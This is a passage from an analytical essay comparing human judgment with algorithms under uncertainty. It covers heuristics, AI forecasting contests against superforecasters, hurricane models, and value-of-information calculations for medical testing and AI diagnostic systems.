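The flu comparison tested a complicated algorithm against a simple one and involved no human forecasters. Gigerenzer calls the simple one a "brain algorithm" because he modelled it on people's habit of relying on recent experience in unstable conditions, but a spreadsheet can apply it. He accepts this, and his later paper *Psychological AI* presents the flu rule as an example of how psychology can improve computer algorithms. Neth and Gigerenzer also include procedures for computer systems in their definition of a heuristic. The result may help a hospital choose an algorithm, but it is no reason to have a doctor check the output. In the bail study described earlier, an algorithm that only added up points did better than 90% of the judges who could overrule it.

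People might still be better at choosing which rule to use. Gigerenzer cites research suggesting that people rely on recent experience only when the more distant past is a poor guide. If so, they can tell when a situation has become unstable, which a machine with one fixed rule cannot. But the flu study can't show this, because the researchers picked the heuristic themselves and tested it on old data, after Google's system had already failed. A machine could also track how well several rules have done lately and switch between them.

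Some heuristics seem to depend on having a human mind, or at least a limited one. In an example from Neth and Gigerenzer, about 60% of Americans correctly answered that Detroit has more inhabitants than Milwaukee, compared with 80% to 90% of British or German people. Many of the Europeans had never heard of Milwaukee, so they picked the city they recognised. A language model that has read about both cities can't use this heuristic, but it hardly needs to because it can look up the populations. People have also used the heuristic to predict elections and Wimbledon matches, where nobody can look up the answer. Even in those cases, a program could imitate it by counting how often each name appears in the news.

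Gigerenzer argues that the principle applies to every algorithm that uses the past to predict a future that is not yet determined, even if today's algorithms are far better than Google's was. That seems right, but the principle applies to people as well. A doctor's experience is also a record of past patients, usually a much shorter one than the machine's. If a new disease makes the old records useless, it does the same to much of the doctor's experience.

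### Prediction and judgment in war

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, reach a similar conclusion using economics. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. *Prediction* means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. *Judgment* means deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and more butter to go with it. Similarly, they argue, demand for human judgment rises when machines make prediction easier, because a prediction is useless until somebody has decided what matters.

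The hospital's 25% threshold for treating a clot shows the difference, since it depends on counting a missed clot as three times as bad as a needless treatment. The machine can estimate the probability of a clot, but a person has to choose that ratio. If the same ratio suits every patient, the hospital can set it once and automate the rest. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to keep a role where the right values vary too much to set in advance. Their medical examples are diabetes, depression and high blood pressure, for which treatment varies widely, partly because patients have different needs.

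They combine the two factors in a table, which looks like this in slightly simplified form:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automation has the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgments about goals** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

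They argue that war falls mostly in the bottom right, because information from the battlefield is unreliable and people disagree about what they are fighting for. Once an AI system becomes good at solving a problem, an intelligent enemy will also try to change the problem or corrupt the data. A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), again concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

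The top-right cell of the table, where the goals are clear and only the facts are in doubt, matters most for the argument from uncertainty. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that automation is risky there, but they don't say that people have the advantage. A soldier with the same poor data may also fire at the wrong target, and the crew of the USS Vincennes did so even with correct data. In their account, people gain the advantage only when the goals are difficult as well, so their case for human judgment rests mainly on uncertainty about goals.

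Better machine prediction can make human judgment more valuable without making it more accurate. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that judgment about life and death is hard and that psychologists have found many obstacles to doing it well. They support their view with economic reasoning and military history, and don't measure how often people and machines are right. An enemy can change the problem, which is a good reason to distrust a machine trained on old battles, but surprise has long been used to defeat human commanders too.

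### How people come to prefer human judgment

People are less likely to use the best available algorithm in less predictable domains. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, attributes this to *diminishing sensitivity* to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels bigger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

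Suppose a shop forecasts its weekly umbrella sales, and how bad an error feels is the square root of its size. The square root is only an illustration. It means that raising an error from 0 to 2 feels 1.4 worse, but raising it from 10 to 12 feels 0.3 worse. In a predictable week, the shop will sell either 99 or 101 umbrellas, with equal chances. In an unpredictable week, it will sell either 80 or 120, again with equal chances. An algorithm that knows these odds forecasts 100 every time. The manager guesses whether sales will be high or low, is right only half the time, and also exaggerates by 2, forecasting 97 or 103 in a predictable week and 78 or 122 in an unpredictable one.

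| Week | Forecast | Possible errors | Average error | Average felt error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Algorithm: 100 | Always 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Predictable | Manager: 97 or 103 | 2 or 4 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Unpredictable | Algorithm: 100 | Always 20 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Unpredictable | Manager: 78 or 122 | 2 or 42 | 22 | 3.9 |

The manager has no information that the algorithm lacks, and the manager's average error is 2 umbrellas larger than the algorithm's in both weeks. In the predictable week, the manager's forecasts also feel worse. In the unpredictable week they feel better, because the manager has an even chance of being almost exactly right, while the algorithm is certain to miss by 20.

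The experiments showed much the same pattern. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, participants made forecasts of varying difficulty and chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, more of them chose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average. In another experiment, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. They seem to have valued perfection for its own sake. Dietvorst says human forecasters could do extremely well.

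When a hospital system reports a 60% chance of a clot, its forecast can never exactly match the outcome, while a doctor who announces that the patient has a clot will be exactly right 60% of the time. The doctor's overconfidence gives a worse expected Brier score, but someone who mainly remembers the perfect answers could easily think the doctor is the better forecaster.

This preference is sometimes reasonable. A rescue team that can search only one valley needs the exact location, so a forecast that points to the middle of the map is useless to it. But where moderate errors do moderate harm, gambling on a perfect answer makes results worse. Dietvorst and Bharti also designed the tasks so that nobody could beat the algorithm on average, so the experiments show that people can prefer human judgment even when it has no advantage. They don't show whether skilled people have an advantage over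 real machines, which forecasting contests test most directly.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of the questions concern regularly published data such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and similar sites, where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability. The organisers consider these "market questions" the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about new, one-off events.

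The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. These findings don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute says only that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

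Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses outdated human forecasts. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, and Good Judgment cites evidence that teams of forecasters outperform individuals. The AI systems have kept improving since then and have answered different, later questions.

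ForecastBench compares the two sides on market questions by how far each beat the market price on its own questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that on the 57 settled market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, an advantage of about 0.017, while Cassi's advantage was 0.022. This comparison is fair only if beating the market was equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus corrected for how certain the market prices were on the humans' questions, which barely changed their result, but other differences between 2024 and 2026 could still matter. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

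Good Judgment's other objection is that the systems may simply copy the market. Participants see a market price from ten days before their forecast is due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score on the *Brier Index*, where 50 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfect:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
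|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Copying the price can't explain Cassi's score, which is almost six points higher than a copier's. Even a system that found and copied the newer price on the due date would score only 72.3. The superforecasters also saw the ten-day-old price, and some of their written explanations mention it. The objection is much stronger against the other systems. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did reliably worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry, including Cassi and the superforecasters, reliably beat it.

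The table also suggests that machines depend indirectly on human judgment. Without the market price, the test models did little better than answering 50% to every question. A market price largely sums up what other people think, so part of the machines' success on these questions comes from earlier human forecasts. Cassi's system is much more elaborate than the test models and might do better without a price. But the parity result is weaker evidence about situations where no crowd has made a forecast yet.

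Some evidence suggests that the best human forecasters can improve on a market. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market data and only matched the market. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. But the gain was tiny, because a 92% forecast that comes true has a Brier score of only 0.0064, where 0 is perfect.

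*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compares superforecasters with a betting market, and no AI system took part. The superforecasters were more accurate across 16 elections, with an average Brier score of 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101. These figures assume a result in Alaska, where counting was not finished, but the superforecasters led either way. About 40% of the gap came from Iowa, where they gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. All 16 races took place on the same day, so a national swing towards one party would affect many of them at once.

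### FutureEval

FutureEval, from the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions as the AI bots in early 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions would not decide which bots made the team.

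The forecasts were made before the events happened, whereas many claims that AI matches superforecasters come from tests on past events. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says it distrusts such tests, partly because information about the outcome can leak into them.

For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

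If the bots give an event a probability of 60% and the professionals give it 66%, the bots score −9.5 when it happens. When it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of "no", 40% and 34%, and the bots score +16.3. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the series so far. The third column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 60%.

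| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent probability | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

In summer 2026, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. The data give no reason to think either team is better, though a modest difference could still exist. In the spring, for example, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The large improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the further change by summer could easily be noise. Good Judgment's remark in July 2026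 that the professionals had won these contests "by a large margin" was true of most of the earlier seasons but not the last two.

In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot. Most bots are much weaker than the best ones. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An organisation that replaced a skilled forecaster with an average bot would probably lose accuracy. To find a good bot, it would need a record of each bot's past results.

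Metaculus reports that the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the average scores were nearly level. The bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. This pattern may not last, since there were only nine multiple-choice questions.

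These results have changed some forecasters' minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he says that they are now close. He still thinks that AI systems lack the knowledge of how things tend to go that people acquire by living. But he has come to believe that this knowledge matters less than he thought, because people often use judgment as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take him a week. (He works with an AI forecasting company, so he is not a neutral observer either.)

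De Neufville's explanation conflicts with Gigerenzer's. If people use heuristics mainly to save time, as de Neufville argues, a machine with plenty of time gains by doing the full analysis. But the extra analysis should sometimes hurt if Gigerenzer is right that heuristics are more accurate because they ignore misleading information. The contests favour de Neufville's view for the kind of question they include, but they don't refute Gigerenzer's, since a language model may use simple rules too. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, which is very close to the recency heuristic.

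### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting is a useful test of human involvement because forecasters see the computer models' predictions before issuing their own. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center compare many models, including one from Google DeepMind, and publish an official forecast. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September 2026 DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It had also been more accurate at most time ranges in 2025. The model and the specialists were about equally accurate in predicting storms' strength.

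Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's model was still ahead at forecasting storms' paths in mid-October, after Hurricane Isaias had struck Florida. Three days before Isaias arrived, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Two older systems that simulate the physics of the atmosphere put the landfall too far west and at least a day late. Meszaros (2026) adds in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models had at first forecast that the storm would head towards Louisiana.

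In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the centre's head of operations, says that the specialist "becomes more important than ever". Individual models' predictions can change wildly from one run to the next, so somebody has to decide which models to trust and how to combine them. Brown also says that an algorithm doesn't analyse live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

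These are plausible ways for a person to help, and the second resembles the private information a doctor gets from examining a patient. But the official forecast already includes whatever the specialists add, and it still predicted storms' paths less accurately than DeepMind's model alone. Some of the gap is excusable because it is easier to pick the best model after the season than during it, though this excuse is weaker in the second year that the same model has led.

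A better defence is that the centre also wants its forecasts to be consistent. Lowry explains that it knowingly gives up some accuracy for this, because evacuations are expensive and people find it hard to act on a forecast that keeps changing. Suppose a model moves a storm's predicted landfall 100 miles east, and the specialist moves the official forecast only 50 miles. The official forecast is off by 50 miles if the new prediction is right, but if the model moves back six hours later, the specialist has avoided half of an unnecessary shift. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's early forecasts shifted far more than the official ones, although its errors were much smaller overall.

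Even so, moving only part of the way towards a new prediction is another simple rule that a machine could follow. The centre's HCCA program already does some of the blending by combining the best-performing models and correcting their biases as it goes, and it had the best record on storm strength in Lowry's September figures. The specialists may still add something, but to find out what, the centre would have to compare its official forecasts with an automatic blend that moved just as gradually towards new predictions.

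Hurricanes are hard to predict but stable in Gigerenzer's sense, because the atmosphere obeys the same physics every year. There are also decades of observations to learn from, so the stable-world principle suggests that a complex algorithm should do well. DeepMind's model handled the 2026 season despite some unusual features, including an intense El Niño and a record number of hurricanes in the Pacific. A hospital has to ask which kind of unpredictability it faces, because predicting the outcome of a common disease is more like forecasting a hurricane, while predicting the outcome of a new one is more like forecasting swine flu in 2009.

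### Kinds of unpredictability outside the contests

All of these contests used questions about events that were defined in advance and settled fairly soon. One of FutureEval's spring questions, for example, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Such questions involve both chance and missing facts, and some concern events with few close precedents. They cover Knightian uncertainty only in part, because nobody can write a question about an outcome that nobody has thought of. A question about the number of flu-related doctor visits, however, could have captured a surprise like swine flu indirectly, because the outbreak changed that number.

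Many of the questions are not very uncertain, either. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. An average over all questions therefore can't show whether people do better relative to machines as uncertainty rises. If people were three points ahead on the more uncertain half of the questions and three points behind on the rest, they would tie overall. A proper test would group the questions by how uncertain they were beforehand and compare people with machines in each group.

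Good Judgment complains that the contests also leave out what its clients ask about, such as new geopolitical situations and emerging risks with little data. It has not found language models equal to superforecasters on such questions, though it admits that the sample is small. FutureEval's questions are all short-term, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade. Longer-term questions would take years to resolve, and by then the AI systems tested would be obsolete.

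The events in these contests, such as Tesla's deliveries or a hurricane's path, don't change in response to the forecasts. An enemy who knows how a system works may change its behavior to fool it, so these results leave Goldfarb and Lindsay's worry about war largely untested. The same gap exists for civilian systems that users try to deceive, such as fraud detectors.

Forecasting contests also need questions with an agreed answer. In a US insurance case that Elliott studied, a judge asked ChatGPT whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as landscaping. A contest has to discard questions like that, because they are about what a word should mean and no later event will show who was right. Metaculus left one of the professionals' 100 spring questions unscored because an ambiguity prevented a clear answer.

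## Gathering more information instead of asking a person

An AI system that is unsure of an answer can give it anyway, pass the case to a person, or gather more information. A hospital's system, for example, might order a scan, look up a patient's prescriptions or ask the patient a question. The argument that uncertainty alone is not enough reason to ask a human rests largely on this third option.

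If the uncertainty comes from a missing fact rather than from chance, the hospital should get the fact from the source that offers the best value for money. A human reviewer is one source, but is often slower, more expensive and less accurate than a test. On this view, uncertainty justifies asking a person only when that is better value than the other ways of learning the fact.

People still take part, but often only to supply facts. A patient might tell the machine which tablets they take, for example, but the machine still makes the decision.

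### What a test and a reviewer are worth

Decision theorists compare sources by their *value of information*. This is the expected loss of the best decision now, minus the expected loss after learning the result and then deciding:

value of information = min E(loss) − E[min E(loss | result)]

Each "min" means choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. In the first term, the hospital must choose the same action for all patients who look the same. In the second, it can choose a different action for each result, and the outer E averages over the results. The value is never negative for someone who uses the result correctly, because they can always ignore it. The value is zero if no possible result would change the decision.

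Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being ill. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 20, and leaving an ill one untreated carries a loss of 100. The expected loss is 80% × 20 = 16 for treating and 20% × 100 = 20 for not treating, so the best decision now is to treat.

A test is right 90% of the time for both ill and healthy patients. If the hospital treats only after a positive result, missed illness adds 20% × 10% × 100 = 2 to the expected loss, and needless treatment adds 80% × 10% × 20 = 1.6. The expected loss falls from 16 to 3.6, so the test is worth 12.4. For a reviewer who is right 75% of the time, the two losses are 5 and 4, for a total of 9, so the reviewer is worth 7.

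If the hospital already has the test result, however, the reviewer is worth nothing. Treatment is the better choice whenever the chance of illness is above one in six, or about 17%. Suppose the reviewer's errors are independent of the test's, so that among ill patients the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the test is wrong, and the same holds among healthy ones. The reviewer's opinion then multiplies or divides the odds of illness by three:

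| Test | Reviewer | Chance of illness | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "Ill" | 87% | Treat |
| Positive | "Healthy" | 43% | Treat |
| Negative | "Ill" | 8% | Don't treat |
| Negative | "Healthy" | 1% | Don't treat |

The reviewer can change the probability a lot, but never moves it across 17%, so the hospital does whatever the test indicates. To change any decision, the reviewer, or a machine in the same role, would have to be right about 88% of the time. Even a second test as good as the first, with independent errors, would be worth only 0.36.

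Prices can reverse the ranking. If the test costs 12 and the reviewer costs 1, the net gain is 0.4 from the test and 6 from the reviewer. Adding the test after the reviewer would reduce the expected loss by a further 5.4, which is less than the test's price, so this hospital should ask the reviewer and skip the test.

Greater uncertainty can also make the reviewer less useful. Suppose the chance of illness is 50%, where a yes-or-no question is most uncertain. Treating everyone then has an expected loss of 10. When the reviewer says "healthy", the chance of illness falls only to 25%, and the hospital should still treat. The test is still worth 4, but the reviewer, who was worth 7 when the chance was 20%, is now worth nothing because the hospital should treat whatever the reviewer says.

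### What private information changes

The result is different if the reviewer can learn something that helps identify the test's mistakes. Among 1,000 patients with a 20% chance of illness, the test clears 740, of whom 20 are ill. Suppose a reviewer talks to all 740 and learns of a symptom that 10 of the 20 ill patients have, along with 10 of the 720 healthy ones. Half of the patients with the symptom are ill, far above the one-in-six threshold for treatment, so the hospital should treat everyone who has it. This prevents losses of 1,000 and adds 200 in needless treatment, a net gain of 800, or 0.8 per patient tested.

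As with Meehl's broken leg, the gain comes from a fact that the test missed and doesn't depend on the reviewer's general accuracy. The gain is about 1.08 per conversation, so the conversations are worthwhile only if each costs less than that. The machine could also ask the patients the same question. The reviewer would then keep an advantage only if patients told a person things they would not tell a machine, or if a person had to see the symptom.

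### An AI that orders its own tests

Most tests of medical AI give the system all the facts at once. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) points out that doctors start with only some of the facts and have to get the rest by talking to patients, examining them and ordering tests.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Microsoft built around this process. The benchmark uses 304 difficult teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The AI system or doctor sees two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the *gatekeeper* has the full file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because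 answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model grades the diagnosis. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a doctor's visit, and test prices are based on a US health system's price list.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. This is a rough value-of-information calculation done in words. By contrast, Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, ordered tests that seemed reasonable but did not reduce its uncertainty as much as possible per dollar.

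In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
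|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All the MAI-DxO rows use o3, which is now well out of date. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO cut o3's costs by 40%, but the small gain in accuracy could have been due to chance, so choosing better questions and tests mainly saved money. Much of the lead over the doctors probably came from the model's existing knowledge of rare diseases, since even GPT-4o was more than twice as accurate as the doctors at a slightly lower cost.

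Further gains from extra information also become more expensive. Going from the budget version to the combined panels costs $4,788 more per case and adds 5.6 correct diagnoses per hundred cases, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying to diagnose a curable cancer but not a condition that clears up by itself.

### How fair the comparison was

The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists who might in practice have referred many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, mainly because the published cases are online. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

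A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, relaxed one of these restrictions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, against 83% for MAI-DxO. Access to references closed about a quarter of the gap. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. The researchers still did not compare MAI-DxO with teams of specialists.

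None of the patients in the 2025 version was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. This favours a system that tests a lot. Suppose the chance of illness in the earlier example is 1% instead of 20%. Sending everyone home has an expected loss of 1. A positive result from the 90% test raises the chance of illness only to about 8%, so the hospital should send the patient home whatever the result, and the test has no value. A system that treated everyone who tested positive would raise the expected loss to 2.08.

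Language models seem to order too much unless someone designs them to consider the price. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. In Microsoft's benchmark, o3 alone cost about 2.6 times as much as the doctors, while MAI-DxO on a budget cost less than the doctors. Overspending is therefore avoidable, but a hospital that simply connected a language model to its ordering system might overspend a lot.

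The gatekeeper is also easier to question than a real patient. It gives clear answers in clinical language and doesn't forget, misunderstand or feel embarrassed. The patient in the hand sanitiser case confessed at the first question, which a real patient might not do.

Evidence from real patients is only beginning to appear. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on AMIE, a Google system that took the medical histories of 100 adults by text chat before their urgent-care appointments and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, which suggests a machine can safely collect information from patients under supervision. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off, and the doctor still made the decisions.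 According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital use MAI-DxO while doctors evaluate them independently.

### Forecasters that search before they answer

AI forecasters get most of their information from the web. The Forecasting Research Institute describes how Cassi AI's system, which roughly matches superforecasters on ForecastBench, breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It discards outdated or irrelevant results, and several models make forecasts from the rest. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

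In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a similar system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right, since nobody will know the outcome until 2040.

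The difference in price matters more for the choice between searching and asking a person. Alexander thinks a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. If the team were somewhat more accurate, the improvement might be worth that much to a government considering a war, but not to someone deciding whether to donate $100 to a new charity.

Searching is only part of what these systems add to a language model. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that all the additions together are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The estimate is about nine months old, and several people in the field told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, that it was too low.

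### Looking something up or asking the user

The superforecaster's range of 5% to 10% came from an ambiguity in the question that searching could not settle. Halving the rate of colds could mean half as many colds, or half as many people who catch one in a given year. Only the person who asked knows which they meant, and asking them takes seconds. A system that can both search and ask therefore needs to work out whether the missing fact can be looked up or has to come from the user.

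Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose that when a system knows which fact it needs but not what the answer is in the present case, it should form a specific question. The system then retrieves the answer if it is in a database, or requests a measurement if somebody can measure it. A person is necessary when the answer exists only in the live situation and takes human interpretation to find.

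Li and Zhao criticise the common instruction to send "complex cases" to a human because it doesn't specify what the human should find out. Their example is a company whose policy is to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. This annoys a customer who only wants to know how much their refund will be. A better instruction is to call a person when the system can't tell which kind of help the customer needs. The proposal is conceptual, and they leave it to others to test.

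*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a related design for groups of AI models that debate a question. If their reasoning is sound but they still disagree, the system declines to answer and lists the disputed answers, the missing evidence and the question that would settle the matter. A doctor would find this more useful than a message that the system is only 60% confident, because the doctor would know what to look for.

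A system that asks a question may get a wrong answer and give it too much weight. Chang and Geng added confident but false hints to 500 maths problems. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 4 points from 99.4%, and GPT-3.5's fell by 8.8 points. These models are several generations old, so the figures may not describe current ones, but they show that information can have negative value in practice. The theory assumes that whoever receives a hint weighs it correctly, but these models sometimes abandoned a right answer because of a false hint. A system that asks its users questions needs some way to judge how reliable the answers are.

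### When more information doesn't help

Chance limits what anyone can learn by gathering more information. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that forecasts of events such as elections have a high irreducible error and that trained people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right, a forecasting system should stop gathering information fairly soon. Reaching the limit would not be a reason to ask a person, though, because a person would face the same limit.

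Gathering information can also harm patients or delay their treatment. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their cost measure leaves out the risk and discomfort of tests and the danger of waiting for results. In the example, the 90% test is worth 12.4. If it harmed one patient in 100 as badly as untreated illness would, it would still be worth 11.4. If it harmed one in eight, it would do more harm than good. Delay could also cancel the test's value. If each hour without treatment does 10 units of harm to an ill patient, the average harm across all patients is 2 units an hour, and after about six hours the hospital would have done better to treat everyone immediately. A quick opinion from a doctor at the bedside could then be worth more than a better test, although the hospital might also start treatment and stop it if the test came back negative.

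Opponents can plant false data. Suppose a bank faces the same numbers as the hospital. 20% of a certain type of payment are fraudulent, blocking an honest payment costs 20, and letting a fraudulent one through costs 100. An automatic check that is right 90% of the time reduces the expected loss from 16 to 3.6. But if fraudsters learn what the check looks for, they can plant data that fools it, and the expected loss can rise again.

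| Share of fraudulent payments that pass the check | Expected loss if the bank trusts the check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 11.6 |
| 72% | 16.0 |
| 90% | 19.6 |

Once more than 72% get through, the bank would do better to ignore the check and block every payment of this type. It may not notice in time, because the check's record on past payments still looks good. Running the same check again, or gathering more data that the fraudsters control, wouldn't help. The bank needs a source of information that the fraudsters haven't learned to fool. That might be an employee who phones the account holder, although fraudsters deceive employees too, or a second automatic check that uses different data.

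A calculation of value also covers only the questions that somebody has thought of. A system with no concept of patients drinking hand sanitiser can't work out the value of asking about it. Li and Zhao address this by collecting cases where a rule failed and looking for the factor it left out. For now, many such factors are known only to experienced staff, who pass them on as stories. Li and Zhao also warn that people can become less candid about failures when a permanent record names those involved. An organisation that replaced its experienced staff with a system trained on its written procedures could therefore lose facts that only those staff knew.

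### Postponing what cannot be undone

Sometimes the best response to uncertainty is to wait. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain. They showed that if people will know more later, waiting can be right even when the project looks profitable on average and the decision-maker doesn't mind risk, because developing now gives up the chance to use that knowledge.

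Suppose there is a 60% chance that a dam will be worth 100 more than the valley it floods, and a 40% chance that it will be worth 100 less. Building it now has an expected gain of 60 − 40, or 20. If the builders wait a year, they will find out which is true and can build only if the dam is worth more. A year's delay lowers the value of the dam by 10, so waiting has an expected gain of 60% × 90, or 54.

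| Situation | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| The dam is permanent, and the builders will know the truth in a year | 20 | 54 |
| The dam is permanent, and the builders will learn nothing | 20 | 10 |
| Removing the dam limits the loss to 10, and the builders will know the truth in a year | 56 | 54 |

Waiting pays only in the first situation, where the choice is hard to undo and useful information is on its way.

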